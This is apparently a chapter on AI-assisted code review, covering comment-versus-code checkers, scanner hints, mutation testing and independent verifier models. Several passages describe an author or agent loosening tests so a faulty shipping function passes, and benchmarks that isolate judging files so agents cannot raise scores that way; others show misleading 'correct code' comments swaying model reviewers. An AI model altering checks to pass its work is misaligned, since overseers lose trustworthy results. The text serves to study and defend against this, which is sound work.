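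Someone also has to extract the claims from the author's prose, and a model that does this reads all the framing. A separate session could extract them and pass on neutral questions, such as "What does the function return at 100, and what does the specification require?" This is the same separation used in quarantine. Nobody appears to have measured whether reviewers judge code better when they receive the author's comments as questions.

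### Tools that compare comments with code

Tools for finding disagreements between comments and code are much older than model reviewers. In *iComment*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2007) describe what they believe was the first tool to do this for comments in ordinary English. It handled two topics: which functions may call which others, and when code must hold a lock (which stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once). The researchers labelled a sample of comments by hand, and the tool learned to turn the rest into rules. It then used static analysis to look for code that broke those rules.

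In Linux, a comment above the function `reset_hardware` required its caller to hold a lock, and the tool found a caller that did not. The developers confirmed the bug and fixed it. In Mozilla, the tool found a similar comment and a caller that released the lock before the call, but the code was right and the comment was out of date.

iComment extracted 1,832 rules from comments in Linux, Mozilla, Wine and Apache, and found 60 disagreements between comments and code. Tan and colleagues classified 33 as bugs and 27 as bad comments. Developers had confirmed 12 of the bugs and 7 of the bad comments by publication. The tool had a false-positive rate of 38.8 percent.

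A later tool, *@tComment* (Tan, Marinov and colleagues, 2012), checked Java documentation about `null` values by running the code. If a word such as "not" appeared within three words of "null" in a parameter's description, the tool inferred that the method should raise an exception, Java's signal for an error, when that parameter was `null`. It then tested this with randomly generated calls. In seven projects, it inferred 2,479 properties with an accuracy of 97 to 100 percent and found 29 disagreements between comments and code. The researchers reported 16, and developers had fixed five by the time of publication, four of them by changing the comment.

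Such a tool can show that the comment and the code disagree, but not which of them is wrong. A comment may also be ambiguous. "Must not be null" could mean that the code throws an exception when given null, or that its behavior in that case is undefined.

The documentation also prevented some false alarms. An ordinary random tester reports an unexpected exception as a possible fault, but @tComment could detect when that exception was documented. A reviewer can use comments in the same way, but an author who misread the specification could document a faulty exception as intended, and the check would then dismiss a real fault.

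Later detectors learned from examples instead of hand-written patterns. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (2024) describes one that uses 64 features of a code change to spot outdated comments. *CCISolver* (2025) uses a small model to screen many comments and flag a few, which a large language model then repairs. Automatic repair is risky in code review because, if the comment states the requirement correctly and the code is faulty, rewriting the comment to match the code would delete the best clue to the fault.

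Just asking a language model to find disagreements works badly. Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2025) found in *DocPrism* that this flagged over 90 percent of functions as inconsistent with their documentation. One reason is that documentation normally leaves out details, and the models treated the omissions as errors. The DocPrism method concentrates on documentation that is wrong rather than incomplete. Compared with standard prompting, it cut the share of functions flagged from 98 to 14 percent and raised F1 from 0.22 to 0.77.

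If the plain prompt caught nearly every real disagreement, the lower F1 score of 0.22 implies that only about one in eight of its flags was right. This estimate is not in the paper, but it fits the researchers' finding that at least 11 percent of the code and documentation pairs they examined contained an error.

None of these tools would flag the shipping docstring, because it agrees with the code. They might catch the bug if the author had copied the requirement into the docstring as "free for orders of 100 or more" and then written `>` by accident. Comment checking works best when the author understood the task but made a mistake while coding.

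### Scanner findings as questions

Static analysis can also supply questions that don't depend on the author's comments. Thornton ran security scanners on the programs in the comment experiment and asked four of the models to verify the findings. A typical finding was a possible SQL injection at line 15, a flaw that lets a user's input change a database query. Detection reached 96.9 percent, the highest of the four remedies, and the models found 27 of the 57 weaknesses that Thornton counts as missed earlier.

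The fairest comparison is with comment stripping, which apparently used the same mix of programs and reached 93.2 percent. Most of the difference came from DeepSeek Chat, which rose from 89.0 to 96.6 percent, and Perplexity Sonar Pro, which rose from 91.0 to 96.6. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each gained about a point or less.

This result is weak evidence about ordinary code, because Thornton had confirmed beforehand that scanners could detect the weakness in every program, so the reviewer received hints only for faults that the scanner could find. The keyword scoring could also credit a model that merely repeated the hint. The test included no safe programs, so nobody knows how often the models would have accepted a scanner's false alarm.

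The author can still silence a scanner with comments such as `# nosec`, so a reviewer should set the scanner to ignore them. A scanner also wouldn't find the shipping fault, because `total > 100` is wrong only in that it doesn't match this shop's rule.

### Checking the author's tests

The author's tests are claims too, about what the right answer is and whether the code returns it. Three steps, in this order, separate what a pass shows from what the author believes:

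1. Run the tests from a trusted copy. Take the project's test files and settings as they were before the author's change, and run them on the new code in a clean environment. Run the author's new and edited tests separately. Compare the number of tests that ran with the number expected, so that a deleted or skipped test shows up.
2. Review the changes to tests separately from the changes to the code. For every new or altered expected answer, find the sentence in the specification that requires it.
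3. Apply a mutation check to the tests whose expected answers are right. Break the code on purpose and see whether they fail.

*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict form of the first step to grade agents that program game rules. After the agent finishes, the benchmark copies the agent's work into a separate container without network access and runs fixed judging files on the copy. The agent can't improve its score by loosening a check, because the benchmark never uses the agent's version of the checks.

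If the shipping function's author loosened an existing test, the first step is enough to reveal the fault, because the original test fails on the author's code. If the author wrote the only test, no trusted version exists, so the reviewer finds the fault in the second step, after looking in the specification for a sentence that requires 5 at 100 and finding one that requires 0.

### Breaking the shipping function on purpose

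Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, explains the mutation check with a similar comparison, in which a developer flips `<` to `>` and checks that at least one test fails. Barnes considers this especially important when a single agent writes the code and the tests and then judges how good the tests are. Tools such as mutmut can make the changes automatically.

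A mutation normally breaks working code, but the shipping function is already faulty. Changing `>` to `>=` fixes it, so the usual interpretation is wrong here.

| Test for an order of exactly 100 | Result after changing `>` to `>=` | Usual interpretation | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's test, which expects 5 | Fails | The test caught the damage | The test rejects the repair |
| Loosened test, which accepts 0 or 5 | Passes | The test is too weak | The test can't distinguish the fault from the repair |

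The author's test scores better on the mutation check than the loosened test, although it is more harmful. The check exposes the loosened test's weakness, but it measures only whether tests respond to a change in the code, not whether their expected answers are right. The comparison with the specification therefore has to come first.

Another mutation shows how little the author's test covers. Changing `>` to `<` reverses the rule, so that small orders ship free and large ones cost 5 to ship. The author's test still passes because it checks only an order of exactly 100, for which the function returns 5 either way. Tests at 99 and 101 would catch the change.

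A surviving mutation doesn't always mean that a test is missing. If the shop prices in whole units, `total >= 100` and `total > 99` give the same result for every order, so no test with a valid total can distinguish them. Barnes notes that such equivalent mutants make the results ambiguous. Someone has to check the surviving mutations before treating them as evidence of missing tests.

Testing the judging files on broken programs can reveal gaps that correct programs don't. For 36 of their tasks, Che and colleagues had 666 broken implementations, each with one required ability removed. Before they used these to improve the judging files, 127 passed. By examining those passes, they found 24 missing checks in 19 of the tasks. Fixing these gaps changed only three of the agents' results from pass to fail, so most of the gaps had not affected the scores.

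Che and colleagues also required the judging files to accept a second correct implementation that worked differently inside. This exposes tests that are too strict, which complements mutation's use of broken programs to expose tests that are too weak. The author's shipping test would fail this requirement because it rejects every correct function.

### Recreating failures on a live system

A team can also test its checks by recreating past faults. Ferris and Bonilla report that on the healthcare platform in their October 2026 case study, tests for known problems were checked by deliberately reintroducing each problem and confirming that the matching test failed. They don't report how many tests missed the problem, so the case study shows that the method was workable but not how many bad tests it found.

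The platform also shows why a check should test the intended outcome. To test its backup monitors, a team could leave the backup steps in place but make the backup unusable, then see whether a monitor raised an alarm.

Checks can also raise false alarms, which do more damage when a program acts on them automatically. One monitor on the platform flagged legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations. The same could happen in code review if an agent automatically rewrote code whenever a bundled test failed. Such an agent might change `>=` back to `>` in the repaired shipping function.

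Ferris and Bonilla also compared the platform's checks with security guidance that nobody had consulted when building them. The checks covered 69 of 84 items, or 82 percent. This measures how many concerns had a check, not whether each check worked.

### Tests that a reviewer writes but does not run

A reviewer can also write its own tests from the specification, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did in a study by Moon and colleagues. When the model traced these tests by reasoning, a "correct code" comment lowered its accuracy on faulty programs by 6.7 points instead of 11.7. But when there was no such comment, tracing the tests reduced its accuracy over correct and faulty programs together from 71.6 to 66.75 percent.

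The published figures also allow a comparison with the misleading comment in place, which the paper does not make.

| Reviewer's method, with "correct code" added | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 88.1% | 48.2% | 70.0% |
| Writes test cases first | 71.9% | 37.0% | 67.5% |

The reviewer made more mistakes overall with the test cases, even where they were supposed to help. It accepted fewer faulty programs, which might still justify the method where a missed fault would be very harmful. By the threshold calculation used for the earlier results, its ability to tell correct programs from faulty ones (d′) fell from about 1.2 to 0.9, both with and without the comment.

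The model could have written a wrong expected answer or made a mistake while tracing the program. Running the tests would remove the tracing mistakes but not a wrong expected answer. A person could then see which test caused the rejection and compare it with the task.

### Tests from an independent verifier

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) measured what happens when an independent model writes tests and a program runs them. The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote three small Python services from specifications, along with its own tests. One service handled documents and payments, another handled room bookings and the third handled equipment loans. Sion and April wrote the specification and faults for the first service, and two models with no other role in the study wrote them for the other services.

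The study used 46 seeded faults. Each was a small edit to a correct reference program, and the edited program still passed the few tests the builder had received. Sion and April compared the builder's tests with those of verifiers that started in a fresh context and saw different material. They repeated the experiment five times for each service. In the table, a wrong test is one that rejects the reference program.

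| Author of the tests | Material seen | Seeded faults detected | Wrong tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Specification, supplied tests, its own program | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| Verifier, same model | Specification | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| Verifier, same model | Specification and program | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| Verifier, same model | Specification first, program later | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| Verifier, GPT-5.5 | Specification first, program later | 85.1% | 2.3% |

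Sion and April preregistered a comparison between the builder and the same-model verifier that saw the specification first. The verifier did better on 11 faults and worse on one, and the two tied on the other 34 (p = 0.006). They did not differ on the equipment service, where both found the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

The builder often implemented a detail correctly but didn't test it. In the payment service, the key that identifies a retried payment had to belong to the user, not to a single login session. The builder got this right, but its tests didn't detect a seeded fault that tied the key to the session. They also missed a similar fault in the markers that keep a user's place in a list of results. Over five runs, the builder's tests caught none of the ten instances of these two faults, while the verifier's tests caught six.

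Independence may not explain the whole difference. Verifiers that saw the program also received up to six mutations that their tests had failed to catch, and could write more tests in response. The verifier that saw only the specification didn't get this help and still detected 5.5 points more than the builder, but Sion and April did not preregister that comparison.

Seeing the program seems to have helped the verifier here, but in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, seeing faulty code made models write worse tests. The builder's finished program was correct in every run of the main study, so it could not mislead the verifier in the same way. This also means the study can't show whether the verifier would have caught the builder's own mistakes. Sion and April don't mention removing comments from the program, so the verifiers that read it may have seen the builder's framing.

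When GPT-5.5 replaced the same-model verifier, it detected fewer faults, but the study tested only one pair of models, so the result may not hold for others.

A bug in the researchers' software distorted the first results. The software called every test without arguments, but some tests needed them because they used a feature that runs the same test on several inputs. These tests crashed on every program, including the reference, and made up 282 of the 323 verifier tests that the study initially counted as invalid. The problem came to light when the builder left its code unchanged and replied that the errors came from the verifier's tests. Sion and April disclose the bug, and the detection rates above exclude the crashed tests. When they ran those tests correctly, the best verifier's detection rate rose to 96.1 percent.

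The defect mattered more for decisions about release. If a single failed test was enough to block a program, the best verifier's tests blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. After the correction, they still did so in 8 of 15, even though only 0.7 percent of its tests were wrong. A rule that blocks on any failure magnifies rare errors. In a suite of 100 tests that are each wrong 0.7 percent of the time, independently of one another, the chance of at least one wrong test is

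1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50, or about 50 percent.

The suite size in this calculation is only an illustration. The error rate alone doesn't predict how often a verifier blocks correct work. GPT-5.5 wrote wrong tests more often but blocked no correct program after the correction. If a specification leaves a point open, the builder's program may pass a test that the reference fails.

A reviewer should therefore treat a failed test as a claim to check, whoever wrote the test. Most of the wrong tests in this study required something the specification left open, such as accepting passwords made of characters the computer can't encode. Sion and April let the builder dispute a failure by pointing to the specification, and a person who can see both the test and the objection decides on release.
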